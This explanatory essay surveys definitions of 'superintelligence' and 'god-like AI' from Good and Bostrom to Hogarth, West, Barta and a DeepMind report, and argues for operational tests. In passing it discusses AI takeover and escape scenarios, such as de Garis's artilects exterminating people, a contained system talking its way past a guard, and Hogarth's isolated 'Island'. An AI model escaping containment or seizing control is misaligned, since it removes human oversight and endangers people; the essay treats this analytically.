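# What "superintelligence" and "god-like AI" mean, and how to define them by what a system can do

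## What superintelligence and an operational definition are

Superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) means an artificial intelligence that would far exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Writers usually place it above artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which in its more modest sense means an AI roughly as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks. Some people prefer a religious comparison, as the investor Ian Hogarth did in 2023 when he wrote of "God-like AI". These terms now appear in laws, open letters and company plans, but the people who use them often don't specify which humans the machine would have to beat, at which tasks, or by how much, and they disagree about all three.

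The vagueness causes problems when a law forbids anyone to build a superintelligence, or a company announces that it has built one, because somebody then has to decide whether a particular system qualifies. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes this complaint mainly about AGI. It argues that a familiar word makes people think they share a goal when they do not, and that nobody can refute a claim whose central term is underspecified. It lists "superintelligence" among the related terms that attract the same sort of disagreement.

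### Good's definition and Bostrom's

The idea is older than the current word for it. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Read literally, this requires the machine to be far better than every person at every intellectual activity, including whatever that person does best. A machine that argued better than every lawyer and proved theorems better than every mathematician would not qualify if its poetry were mediocre.

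Good used the definition to argue that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Much of the paper presents a theory of how assemblies of brain cells might produce thought and meaning, which Good expected to explain part of the first ultraintelligent machine's behaviour. His argument didn't require a way to check whether a given machine met the definition, and he didn't offer one.

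The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to settle the modern usage of "superintelligence", though his wording changed over the years. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition left open whether the intellect is a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else, and whether it has conscious experience. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no single person can, but in his view they are not intellects, and they do worse than one human brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

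In a 2009 piece for the website Edge, Bostrom wrote of a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". Most people now quote the definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) reproduces the passage, in which Bostrom "tentatively" uses the term "superintelligence" for any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version replaces "smarter" with "cognitive performance", which is closer to something an observer could score. It also replaces "the best human brains" with "humans", which is a looser standard than his original one.

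### What makes a definition operational

An operational definition states a test or observation for deciding whether a term applies. The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who worked on extreme pressures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every known gauge broke down at those pressures. He had to ask what it meant to claim a record pressure that no instrument could measure, and he had to invent a succession of new measures as the pressures increased.

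Bridgman turned the worry into a general method in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), starting with length. You can measure a table by laying a ruler along it. Astronomers work out the distance to the Moon from the time light takes to get there and back. For a remote star, the light would take too long to return, so they rely on a much longer chain of reasoning. Bridgman thought that, strictly speaking, these procedures define different concepts that share a name. Physicists may keep the single name for practical purposes if the procedures give the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever more than one of them works.

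A driving test is an everyday example of an operational definition. Two honest people may disagree about whether a nervous learner "can drive", because the phrase is vague. But they can both check whether the learner drove for forty minutes on public roads with an examiner in the car and made no serious mistake. That standard specifies the task, how long it takes, how much error the examiner will tolerate and who decides.

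"Can drive" means more than passing the driving test. Bridgman once wrote that a concept is nothing more than a set of operations, but he later admitted that this went too far. If the test were the whole meaning, nobody could sensibly ask whether it was a good test, and people often ask that about driving tests. The philosopher Carl Hempel also objected that a science with a separate concept for every measuring procedure would break up into disconnected parts. A more modest kind of operational definition survived these objections. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, didn't deny that hunger is a feeling, but he defined it as time since the last feeding because he needed something that an experimenter could control.

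Psychologists tried to define intelligence operationally about a century ago, with mixed results. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this a narrow definition, useful only as a starting point, and wished his colleagues had picked a more technical word, since "intelligence" ordinarily means something much broader. The journalist Walter Lippmann had already attacked the tests in the *New Republic*. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), he pointed out that because a score is a number, it is easy to mistake the test for something like a foot rule. People know how to isolate length in a row of soldiers or a heap of bricks, but nobody had isolated intelligence in that way.

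### Five things to fix

A checkable definition of "superintelligence" has to specify the tasks, the people the AI competes against, the resources each side gets, the margin by which the AI must win, and the test procedure.

Lippmann illustrated why the tasks come first. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, he asked readers to imagine a committee of sports experts told to measure all men's true athletic capacity, for their whole careers, with a test lasting no more than an hour. The committee would be stuck at once, because no one-hour test can rank sprinters against wrestlers, though both are athletes. Mental work is just as varied. Good's definition requires *all* intellectual activities, which is clear but gives no list. Bostrom's "practically every field" allows exceptions without limiting how many or which ones. "Domains of interest" depends on whose interest counts. Blili-Hamelin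 and colleagues argue that such choices are partly about what people value, even when they look purely technical, and it is hard to see how a list of tasks that includes "general wisdom" could avoid that.

The choice of tasks also decides whether superintelligence already exists. If chess is the only task on the list, computers passed the threshold decades ago. Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence, and Erler and Müller give as examples Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level.

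The older wordings are clearest about whom the machine must outperform. Good's "any man however clever" and Bostrom's "best human brains" both compare it with the top individual in each field. In the 2014 wording, the comparison is only with "humans", which could mean typical people, the best people, or everyone working together. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used the last and hardest of these comparisons when they wrote about systems whose capabilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole".

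The difference matters for Good's own argument that a machine better than any *person* could design better machines. People rarely design such machines alone. Bostrom noted in the 1990s that a new chip took about 400 engineers, and a machine better than each of them might still be worse than all 400 working together. Running 400 copies of the machine may well solve this problem, and Bostrom lists copying among the advantages of artificial minds, since each copy starts with everything its predecessors have learned. But the argument then depends on how many copies the machine gets, which the definition doesn't mention.

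A definition of superintelligence has to say what resources the system and the people it is compared with may use, and neither Good nor Bostrom does this. The simplest example is time. Critics of the early intelligence tests complained that the time limits penalised people who worked slowly but accurately. Boring answered that intelligence is like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so a slow thinker can do the same work but needs longer. With a generous enough time limit, the gap he wanted to measure would shrink. Resources also affect comparisons between AI and people. An AI might match what a good engineer does in an afternoon only if it has a month and a warehouse of computers, and a mathematician might do worse without a library.

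Preparation is harder to account for. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares a person stopping someone from taking their chewing gum with the retail chain Target stopping a shoplifter. Target reacts just as fast without any extra thinking at that moment, because it may have spent months or years working out its procedures and putting a guard by the door. An AI's training is preparation on a huge scale, and counting it towards the time the AI took can change who wins.

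All the wordings require a large margin ("far", "much", "greatly") without specifying how large. In some fields, such as chess, the margin can be measured. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91 percent against the weaker player, so a definition could name a number of points. No such scale exists for social skills. In *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry from 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried to do without a scale by grading performance within a single domain. A "weakly superhuman" system beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. A "strongly superhuman" system beats all humans by a significant margin, but this leaves "significant" undefined.

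His entry does fix a flaw that Good and Bostrom both missed. Nothing can "greatly exceed" human performance on a task that humans can already do perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a careful child can force a draw against any opponent, so a strict reader of Good would have to conclude that an ultraintelligent machine is impossible. Yudkowsky therefore requires a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain, where optimal means that nobody could do better.

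The definition still needs a test procedure that specifies who sets the problems, whether the system has seen them before, how many failures it may have, and who marks the answers. Good and Bostrom leave all of this open. Bridgman's problem with his gauges also returns here. An exam written for people can't distinguish between candidates once they all get full marks, so measuring far above human level requires a new exam and some reason to think that it measures the same thing as the old one. Marking is also a problem, because although a person can sometimes check a proof they could never have found, it is much less clear how anyone would mark an answer that was supposed to show more wisdom than the examiner has.

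Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a score) soon becomes a target, and developers chase the score whether or not it reflects performance in real use. They are wary even of benchmarks that researchers designed to define AGI more carefully. The warning seems right about any single benchmark, but it is a weak reason to leave a test procedure out of the definition. A definition with no test is open to their other complaint, that nobody can show a claim to be false.

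### Thinking, capability and power

A definition could specify all five things and still measure something other than what its readers care about. People tend to use "superintelligent" without distinguishing how well a system thinks, what it can bring about, and what it is allowed or positioned to do. A person can easily rank high on one of these and low on another.

Suppose the most brilliant strategist alive is a prisoner, locked in a cell with a pencil and some paper but no telephone, post or visitors. Her country's head of state is a man of middling intellect. Intelligence is what would let her easily outscore him on the same exam.

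Capability is what someone can bring about on a stated kind of task with stated resources. Suppose a woman in a cell can use a pencil to prove a theorem that another person couldn't prove in a lifetime. She couldn't found a company from the cell, but with a telephone and a bank account she might manage it in a month. Her capability changes with her resources, even though her mind stays the same. Someone can also score high on a test without being capable of a particular task, or score low and still be capable of it. Boring mentions competent army surgeons who did badly in the intelligence tests but had the knowledge and skill for their work, and nobody questioned their value to the army.

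Power depends on a person's position, so it can change while their intelligence stays the same. A head of state can mobilise an army by signing an order because of the office he holds and the people who obey it. If he loses an election, he loses that power but thinks as well as before. A prisoner whose guard forgets to lock her door gains an unauthorised way out but doesn't become more intelligent.

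As early as 1951, Turing distinguished how intelligent a machine is from how much power it has. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his remark that a machine might come to think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people kept it subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they ought to feel greatly humbled.

Writers conflate the three because one can turn into another. The prisoner might talk a guard into opening the door. Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe player can't win on the board, but in a real room it might sabotage its opponent if it pursued a win hard enough. How easily good thinking becomes power, though, depends on the guard and the door as well as the prisoner, so it is a question about the world that people can argue about with evidence. If a writer defines superintelligence to include the ability to take over, then the claim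 that a superintelligence could take over is true by definition and uninformative.

The same distinction applies to machines. Suppose a laboratory runs an exceptionally able system on an isolated computer, where a single researcher reads everything it produces, while a mediocre program has the authority to switch parts of a national power grid on and off. The second system could do more immediate damage, but only the first could be a superintelligence in Good's sense or Bostrom's, since "intellectual activities" and "cognitive performance" are both about thinking. Bostrom's early wording makes the distinction less clear in one respect, because it includes social skills, which are hard for an isolated system to show.

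## What writers mean when they call an AI god-like

Most gods have both exceptional minds and exceptional power, so a writer who calls an AI "god-like" may mean that it thinks brilliantly or that it can reshape the world. The word also suggests qualities unrelated to performance, such as being good or deserving worship. Writers rarely specify which of these qualities they mean, or how much of it the machine would need.

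### Six divine attributes

Writers who call an AI god-like may have in mind any of at least six attributes of a god. An omnipotent being can do anything or, in a more careful version, anything that doesn't involve a contradiction. An omniscient being knows every truth and has no false beliefs. An omnipresent being is everywhere at once, which for a machine would presumably mean having sensors, copies of itself or ways of acting everywhere. A perfectly good being always does what is right. An inscrutable being has a nature and reasons that people can't understand. A being worthy of worship deserves devotion, which is more than fear or admiration.

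Omnipotence, omniscience, omnipresence and perfect goodness are all-or-nothing. A being that can't do even one possible thing isn't omnipotent, however far it outdoes people at everything else. A writer who calls an AI "god-like" can invoke the grandeur of these absolute qualities while claiming only an unstated degree of them.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wanted to discuss religion without getting stuck on absolutes such as omnipotence and omniscience, which he distrusted. He considered the old question of whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. Either answer seems to limit God's power. Wiener agreed that one could dismiss this as a quibble about words, but he thought it pointed to a real difficulty, because infinity doesn't behave like an ordinary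 quantity. For example, infinity minus infinity has no single value. He concluded that omnipotence and omniscience are "loose ways of asserting very great power and very great knowledge", and that people use them to express reverence. If he was right, "god-like power" just means very great power, and a reader still needs to know how great.

Inscrutability is much easier to achieve, because it depends on who is trying to understand the system. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in 1988 that God is what mind becomes once it has gone "beyond the scale of our comprehension". Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?* quotes him and discusses Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), in which people fail to understand a sentient planet, though they also struggle to understand each other. Software can be inscrutable without being especially clever. Kuznetsov's *Divine Omniscience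 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in a theology journal, describes a "black box" as a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose way of reaching decisions is hidden. Many existing programs, including some that only sort photographs, fit that description.

Kuznetsov also applies divine terms to present technology. He thinks AI's ability to process large amounts of data, for example to predict storms and markets, evokes omniscience, and that self-driving cars and medical diagnosis evoke omnipotence. He calls these resemblances shadows of divinity, because a machine has no consciousness or faith, and a company can compile a detailed profile of someone without wishing them well. But if predicting storms is enough to make a system resemble a god, the description also fits a national weather service.

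A machine doesn't need much ability to be worshipped. In E. M. Forster's novella *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground inside a vast machine that supplies their food, music and company, and they come to worship it. One character venerates its instruction manual. The University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina* points out that Forster's machine isn't sentient. Counting such a machine's worshippers wouldn't show that it deserved worship.

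### Wiener, Vinge and de Garis

Wiener's book compares the engineer to God and the machine to a creature God made, though its title might suggest a machine god. His example was a checkers program by A. L. Samuel of IBM that improved with experience. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whom God created. Wiener argued that nobody can have a real contest with an omnipotent opponent, so if this contest is real, God must be less than omnipotent. An inventor who builds a machine to play against is likewise a "limited creator" who may lose to his own creation.

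The machine in this story has none of God's attributes, and Wiener gave no figure for its abilities. He did explain that an omniscient player would find chess as trivial as tic-tac-toe, because it would know the best move in every position.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described superhuman machines as gods in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that our existing models of the world would then stop working, a point he called the Singularity. In considering whether people could build rules for safe behaviour into such a machine, he asked the reader to imagine a willing slave with a thousand times the reader's capabilities, who could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. He wrote that we would never really understand the resulting universe,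 but that it would be full of "benevolent gods". Vinge doubted that this would happen, because he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and that competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

These gods are capable, kind and hard to understand, and they take orders, so they resemble the genie of the lamp more than the God of Job. Vinge's number measures speed. A machine that can do everything you can in a thousandth of the time is a thousand times faster than you. But Vinge thought speed was the less important kind of superiority. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs faster, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He believed that "strong superhumanity", which would be more than extra speed, was the better guide to the future, but he found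 it hard to say exactly what it would be like.

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains in Japan and later in China, calls a hugely intelligent machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) wrote that artilects might turn themselves into "superbeings" beyond human comprehension, and that an artilect is by definition beyond human control. He also noted that any machine is subject to the same physical laws as everything else, which rules out strict omnipotence.

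By 2008 de Garis was describing artilects as "godlike". *The Artilect War*, a conference paper of his, explains where his figures came from. He took the brain to have about 100 billion (10¹¹) neurons, each with about 10,000 (10⁴) connections, and each connection to carry at most about 10 bits a second. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁶ bits a second. He imagined a hand-held object that stores one bit on each of its trillion trillion (10²⁴) atoms and can switch each atom in a quadrillionth of a second, and he put its speed at roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second. (The multiplication gives 10³⁹, but a factor of ten hardly matters here.) On his figures, the hand-held artilect is 10²⁴ times faster than the brain, and an asteroid-sized one, at 10⁵² bits a second, is 10³⁶ times faster.

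These are processing speeds, and de Garis doesn't show how to get from speed to intelligence. The 2008 paper says that the artilect would be godlike "if" neuroscience showed people how to make it intelligent. In an earlier essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he conceded that speed and size don't automatically amount to intelligence, though he called them prerequisites. Yet his book *The Artilect War* jumps in a few lines from a trillion trillion stored bits to machines "trillions of trillions of times smarter than we are". In the paper of the same name, he says that the best supercomputers were already close to his figure for the brain but were far from intelligent by human standards. The fastest supercomputers have since exceeded that figure many times over, and nobody thinks their speed makes them gods.

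The figures also shift. In Vice's interview *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, de Garis imagined a grain of sand with one bit on every atom, each switching a trillion times a second, and said it would have more computing ability than the brain "by a factor of a billion or something". But even a fine grain, a tenth of a millimetre across, has roughly 10¹⁷ atoms, so on his assumptions it would make 10²⁹ switches a second. That is ten trillion times his figure for the brain. The factor of ten thousand between the two estimates doesn't affect his point, so the number is probably there to express awe, much as Wiener said of omnipotence.

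De Garis thought his god-like artilects might come to see people as pests and wipe them out, and that their complexity would make them unpredictable. He expected Cosmists, his name for the people who wanted to build artilects, to treat the project as a kind of religion. When he asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build them, they usually split between 40/60 and 60/40.

### Levandowski's church

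Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who developed self-driving cars at Google, took the idea of worship literally. In 2015 he filed papers for a religious nonprofit called Way of the Future. Its stated aim, quoted in the University of Chicago Divinity School essay, was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". "Realization" could mean either building a god or discovering one that already exists.

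According to Greg Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that by "god" he meant something "a billion times smarter than the smartest human", not something that makes lightning or causes hurricanes. He asked what else anyone would call it.

Levandowski's number has no unit. One rope can be twice as long as another because length has a zero point and equal steps. IQ scores only show where people stand relative to each other, so someone who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Nobody has a scale on which "a billion times smarter" or de Garis's trillions of trillions could be true or false. A claim of "a billion times faster" could be checked, but then Vinge's question about the dog would apply.

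He closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining money, more than $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. When he announced its return in November 2023, he gave a different description of what its members would worship. Epstein quotes him telling Bloomberg about things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything", and maybe help and guide people. According to EnterpriseAM, he said that people attribute these characteristics to God. This description amounts to omniscience and omnipresence, which don't follow from his earlier claim about intelligence. A machine a billion times smarter than any person could still be kept in a sealed room with no view of the world, and a network of cameras could record almost everything without understanding it.

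Levandowski hoped the machine would be good but didn't count on it. The Hustle's *Anthony Levandowski wants to start a futuristic religion… seriously* quotes his wish that it would see people as "beloved elders" and take care of them. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* describes a peaceful transfer of power from humans to machines as one aim of his church. People who believed the machine would be perfectly good wouldn't need to win its favor beforehand.

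Scholars of religion asked about worship, transcendence and wisdom rather than how many times smarter the machine was. In TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI*, Robert Cummings Neville of Boston University said that nothing in principle kept AI out of religion, but he couldn't tell whether the church meant to worship AI, use it to model God or set up religious practices with it. Brian Wilson, a historian of American religion, thought a super-intelligent computer would need something transcendent about it, and asked what kind of wisdom it would offer.

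### Hogarth's "God-like AI"

In an April 2023 essay in the *Financial Times*, Ian Hogarth argued that a few private companies were racing to build a dangerous technology without democratic oversight. Hogarth had himself invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. The essay was apparently the most-read story on the newspaper's website soon after it appeared.

Hogarth introduced "God-like AI" as a new name for AGI, which he said usually means a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can. He thought a three-letter acronym didn't capture the enormity of such a system. But many writers place AGI well below superintelligence, and in one sense of the term an AGI only has to match the median human. Hogarth's own usage isn't consistent either. He later writes that much of the debate is about whether AGI will be God-like or only "human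 level" when it arrives, which treats God-like AI as just one possible kind of AGI.

The company leaders Hogarth quotes use plainer words. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said on the company's podcast in 2022 that he had always dreamed of AGI helping to cure diseases like Alzheimer's. Hogarth himself adds that God-like AI would make this possible. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, warned in 2011 that a "superintelligent machine" could get rid of people efficiently if it decided to. Early in 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". The Go champion Ke Jie did make the religious comparison, but only about skill at Go. After playing DeepMind's program in 2017, he said it had become "like a god of Go".

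Hogarth also wanted the category to have legal force. In a thought experiment he called the Island, experts trying to build God-like AI would work in a single, highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks, and all other attempts to build it would be illegal.

His definition requires a computer to be superintelligent, learn and develop autonomously, understand its environment without supervision, and be able to transform the world around it. He adds that such a system *could* be beyond human control or understanding, so the definition doesn't require this. He also doesn't require the system to be good, and he specifies no quantities. Useful test cases for the definition are a thermostat, a large corporation and a current AI agent (a program, usually built on a language model, that can operate software and work through a long task with little help).

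A thermostat isn't superintelligent by anyone's definition. A corporation isn't a computer, and Bostrom's definition excludes companies. The agent is harder to judge because it does some tasks better than almost anyone but makes silly mistakes at others. The answer depends on which tasks are included and which people it is compared with. Hogarth wrote in 2023 that AI was already superhuman at a huge number of tasks but that God-like AI had not arrived, so he must have required more than that, but he doesn't say what.

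Requiring a system to learn excludes fewer systems than one might expect. An old-fashioned thermostat doesn't learn, but some newer ones learn a household's routine and adjust the heating to suit it. A corporation does research, retrains its staff and reorganises itself. An agent can keep notes and write new tools, although its underlying model usually stays the same until the developer trains it again. Hogarth hints at a stricter reading near the end of the essay, where he says that people have so far remained a necessary part of how AI learns and that someone will eventually remove them from the process. This suggests testing whether a system would keep improving if everybody stopped working on it. The learning thermostat would improve for a few weeks and then stop, and a corporation with nobody working for it would stop functioning. An agent could keep improving its notes and tools, but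 its developer still decides when and how to train the next model.

"Without supervision" can mean two things. In machine learning, supervised training means giving a program labelled examples, such as biopsy images marked as cancerous or healthy. Language models learn much of what they know from ordinary, unlabelled text, so in this sense today's agents already come close to meeting the criterion. In everyday speech, supervision means that someone is watching. The thermostat does fairly well in this sense, since it can track a room's temperature for years unattended. Whether it understands the room depends on whether understanding takes more than responding correctly. A corporation has directors and regulators watching it, though its staff may know its market better than any of them.

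All three can transform the world around them. The thermostat warms a cold room, the corporation can remove the top of a mountain to mine coal, and the agent can rewrite a company's files or spend its money. This condition can't exclude anything until it specifies how much of the world must change, how quickly, and whether anyone is trying to prevent it.

Hogarth retells a story that suggests the sort of scale he had in mind. In a 2021 lecture, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined the UN asking an AGI to make the oceans less acidic. The AGI invents a catalyst that does the job but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A quarter of the oxygen is at least a definite amount. An amount isn't enough by itself, however, because single-celled cyanobacteria began filling the atmosphere with oxygen in the first place, and nobody calls them god-like. They took hundreds of millions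 of years over it and weren't trying to achieve anything. A scale for god-like power would therefore have to include speed and the ability to bring about a chosen result. (Russell's machine didn't choose to use up the oxygen, but it did choose what to do about the oceans.)

Hogarth's conditions work together, and requiring superintelligence already excludes the thermostat. But then the condition about transforming the world only matters for a superintelligent system that can't transform it. The Island would contain such a system. If the security worked, the machine inside could change nothing beyond the walls, so by Hogarth's definition it wouldn't be God-like AI until someone connected it to an outside network. He presumably means that it could transform the world if it got out. In that case, the definition has to include what resources the machine would have outside and who would be trying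 to stop it.

Readers on an online forum about AI risk disagreed about the phrase "God-like AI" in Hogarth's essay. One praised the essay but called the phrase sensationalist, arguing that more suitable terms existed and that this one was a distraction that gave critics an easy target. Hogarth reports that one critic, the Distributed AI Research Institute, had already dismissed fears of this kind as "hype" that helps companies attract attention and capital. Another reader defended the phrase as short and accurate, arguing that people have long associated superhuman abilities with gods, and that "God-like" refers to gods as human cultures have imagined them, whether or not any god exists.

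Calling an AI god-like doesn't commit a writer to believing in a god, just as calling a horse unicorn-like doesn't commit one to believing in unicorns. But the phrase conveys what the writer means only if the reader has a similar god in mind. A reader brought up on the Bible may take it as a claim about unlimited power, while one brought up on Greek myths may think of a god with limited power, such as Hephaestus, a lame blacksmith whom Zeus threw off Mount Olympus.

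### West's limited gods

In *Semi-Autonomous Godlike Artificial Intelligence (SAGAI) Is Conceivable*, Robert West (2024) of University College London compares AI to gods of the more limited kind. He expects there to be quite a few godlike systems, and he says they would be subject to cause and effect, like any material thing. West defines general intelligence by behaviour. A system has it if its output, across a wide range of tasks, meets the standards by which we call people intelligent. The system is godlike if it does this with superhuman knowledge and a superhuman capacity to process information. It is semi-autonomous if it can prompt itself and pursue a continuing purpose, instead of waiting for one instruction at a time.

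West asks whether these systems will resemble Kali, whom he describes as the Hindu god of death and destruction, or Thor, the Norse god who protects humanity. Thor is immensely strong but limited. In the myths, giants fool him with illusions and a serpent's venom kills him. Kali is a less clear example of a limited god, because some Hindus worship her as the supreme being, but West uses her only to stand for destruction. He thinks the outcome could depend on whether the systems serve the wishes of a rich oligarchy or the general public. So a system can be "godlike" in his sense without being good or all-powerful.

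This makes West's version easier to discuss than one that hints at omnipotence, but he doesn't give any amounts either. "Superhuman knowledge" could describe a search engine. He also says people can already program computers to be much more intelligent than humans at the kind of task found in intelligence tests. A godlike program must then differ from an ordinary one in the range of tasks it can do, and he doesn't say how wide that range has to be. Elsewhere he writes that a few oligarchs have "almost Olympian" control over the world's wealth and resources, which comes from their position and not their intelligence.

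West also says that we attribute godlike and magical qualities to things we do not understand. If that is part of why a system seems god-like, it would seem less so once people understood how it reached its answers, even though its abilities had not changed.

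## What no physical system could know or do

Any machine must obey the laws of physics. It needs power, its signals take time to travel, and its instruments have limited precision. These limits rule out strict omnipotence, but it is less obvious how much of the rest of the comparison with a god holds.

### Barta's trade-off

In the draft paper *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence* (2023), Walter Barta adapts the God of classical theism, who is all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good, to a machine by replacing "omni-" with "optimally". A godlike superintelligence would be optimally capable ("as powerful as possible"), optimally knowledgeable ("as intelligent as possible") and optimally aligned ("as good as possible"). Barta treats alignment, which means acting on the values people want an AI to have, as the machine's version of goodness. This definition at least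 sets the required amount of each quality, which is as much as physics allows.

Barta then argues that no such machine can exist. His model is the problem of evil. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1955 that an all-powerful and wholly good God couldn't coexist with the evil in the world. Barta thinks theologians can find ways around this, because they can always conceive of another metaphysical arrangement. Engineers can't conceive their way around physics, so he finds the impossibility more plausible for a machine than for God. An appendix sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

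1. A godlike superintelligence would be optimally capable.
2. It would be optimally intelligent.
3. It would be optimally aligned.
4. If the best design for intelligence and capability isn't also the best design for alignment, then a physical system with optimal intelligence or capability doesn't have optimal alignment.
5. If the two designs are the same, then no gain in intelligence or capability at the optimum costs any alignment.
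6. Some gain in intelligence or capability at the optimum does cost some alignment.

It follows that a godlike superintelligence doesn't exist. The logic is valid, so anyone who accepts all six premises has to accept the conclusion. But the first three premises only define the term, and the next two explain what a trade-off is. The argument therefore depends on the sixth premise, that the trade-off exists.

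Barta offers two kinds of support for it. One is that people should assume a trade-off by default. Proving that greater capability never reduces alignment would require checking every possible gain in capability, but a single example would prove that it sometimes does. That is true, but a claim that needs only one example can still be false. A single even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes would refute Goldbach's conjecture, but mathematicians don't assume that such a number exists.

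Barta's better evidence is that engineers usually have to trade one goal against another. A car designer eventually reaches a design that can't go faster without burning more fuel. Economists and engineers call the set of all such designs the Pareto frontier. But his comparisons with other technology each show a limit on one quantity rather than a trade-off. He mentions that nobody can make a perfectly pure material, a perfectly efficient heat engine or a particle that reaches the speed of light.

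Heat engines do trade efficiency against power, though Barta doesn't mention this. An engine would have to run infinitely slowly to reach the highest efficiency that physics allows, so it would deliver no power. Power stations still run on engines that are fairly good at both. If capability and alignment trade off in the same way, no machine can be the best possible at both, but one could still be enormously capable and very nearly as well aligned as possible. How steep the trade-off is matters much more than whether it exists, and Barta doesn't estimate the steepness.

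Barta also supports his argument with four scenarios. A machine might need so much energy to observe the smallest particles that the experiment destroys it. It might discover that morality has no objective basis and stop caring about it. It might decide that morality is only a code for weak beings who are roughly equal. Or more efficient ways of surviving might crowd out kindness, as an invasive species crowds out native ones. Barta says that only one of these has to be true, and that each deserves some credence because nobody can strictly disprove any of them.

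Giving some credence to each scenario doesn't make it likely that at least one is true. If each of the four had a 1 percent chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one was true would be about 4 percent. Barta gives no probabilities, so he can't conclude that a trade-off is likely. The scenarios are also weak individually. He admits that a machine might foresee the fatal experiment and skip it, and many philosophers who think morality has no objective basis are still committed to treating people decently.

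Barta concludes that governments should demand airtight proof that aligned superintelligence is possible before letting anyone try to build a superintelligence. This argument doesn't justify that policy, though others might. It shows at most that a superintelligence can't be *optimally* aligned while also being optimally intelligent and capable. Most people who worry about AI would be happy with a machine that was good enough.

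### Power without goodness

Barta's definition requires goodness, so it also excludes the machine that most writers on AI risk fear. A superintelligence that took over the world and killed everyone would fail his third premise, so he wouldn't call it godlike, and his proof wouldn't rule it out. Neither Hogarth nor de Garis required a godlike machine to be good. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) described a belief he had once found convincing, that a superintelligent machine would suddenly arrive with complete power over humanity. He thought this "god scenario" could end in salvation, extinction or something worse, so the machine could be good or bad.

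Removing goodness from Barta's definition removes the contradiction, because his trade-off sets alignment against intelligence and capability. The definition then describes a machine as powerful and knowledgeable as physics allows, which raises the question of what the physical limits are.

### Six kinds of limit

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after it reaches human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define superintelligence as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts. They think AI is unlikely to stop improving near human level, at least if one counts many AIs working together. But they write that "ASI is neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list six kinds of limit, the first of which covers four results in physics.

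| Limit | What it means |
|---|---|
| Physics: speed of light | No signal can travel faster than light, so distant parts of a machine can't coordinate instantly. |
| Physics: Landauer's principle | Erasing one bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. |
| Physics: Bremermann's limit | A kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. |
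| Physics: Bekenstein bound | A finite space with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. |
| Real time | An experiment that nobody can simulate accurately takes as long as it takes, however fast the experimenter thinks. |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible to make, and the possible ones take time, energy and materials. |
| Ignorance | Measurements have limited precision, which limits how well anyone can predict or control things. |
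| Complexity | Some problems grow so fast in difficulty that, in the worst case, no known method can solve large ones exactly in a practical time. |
| Logic | No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. |

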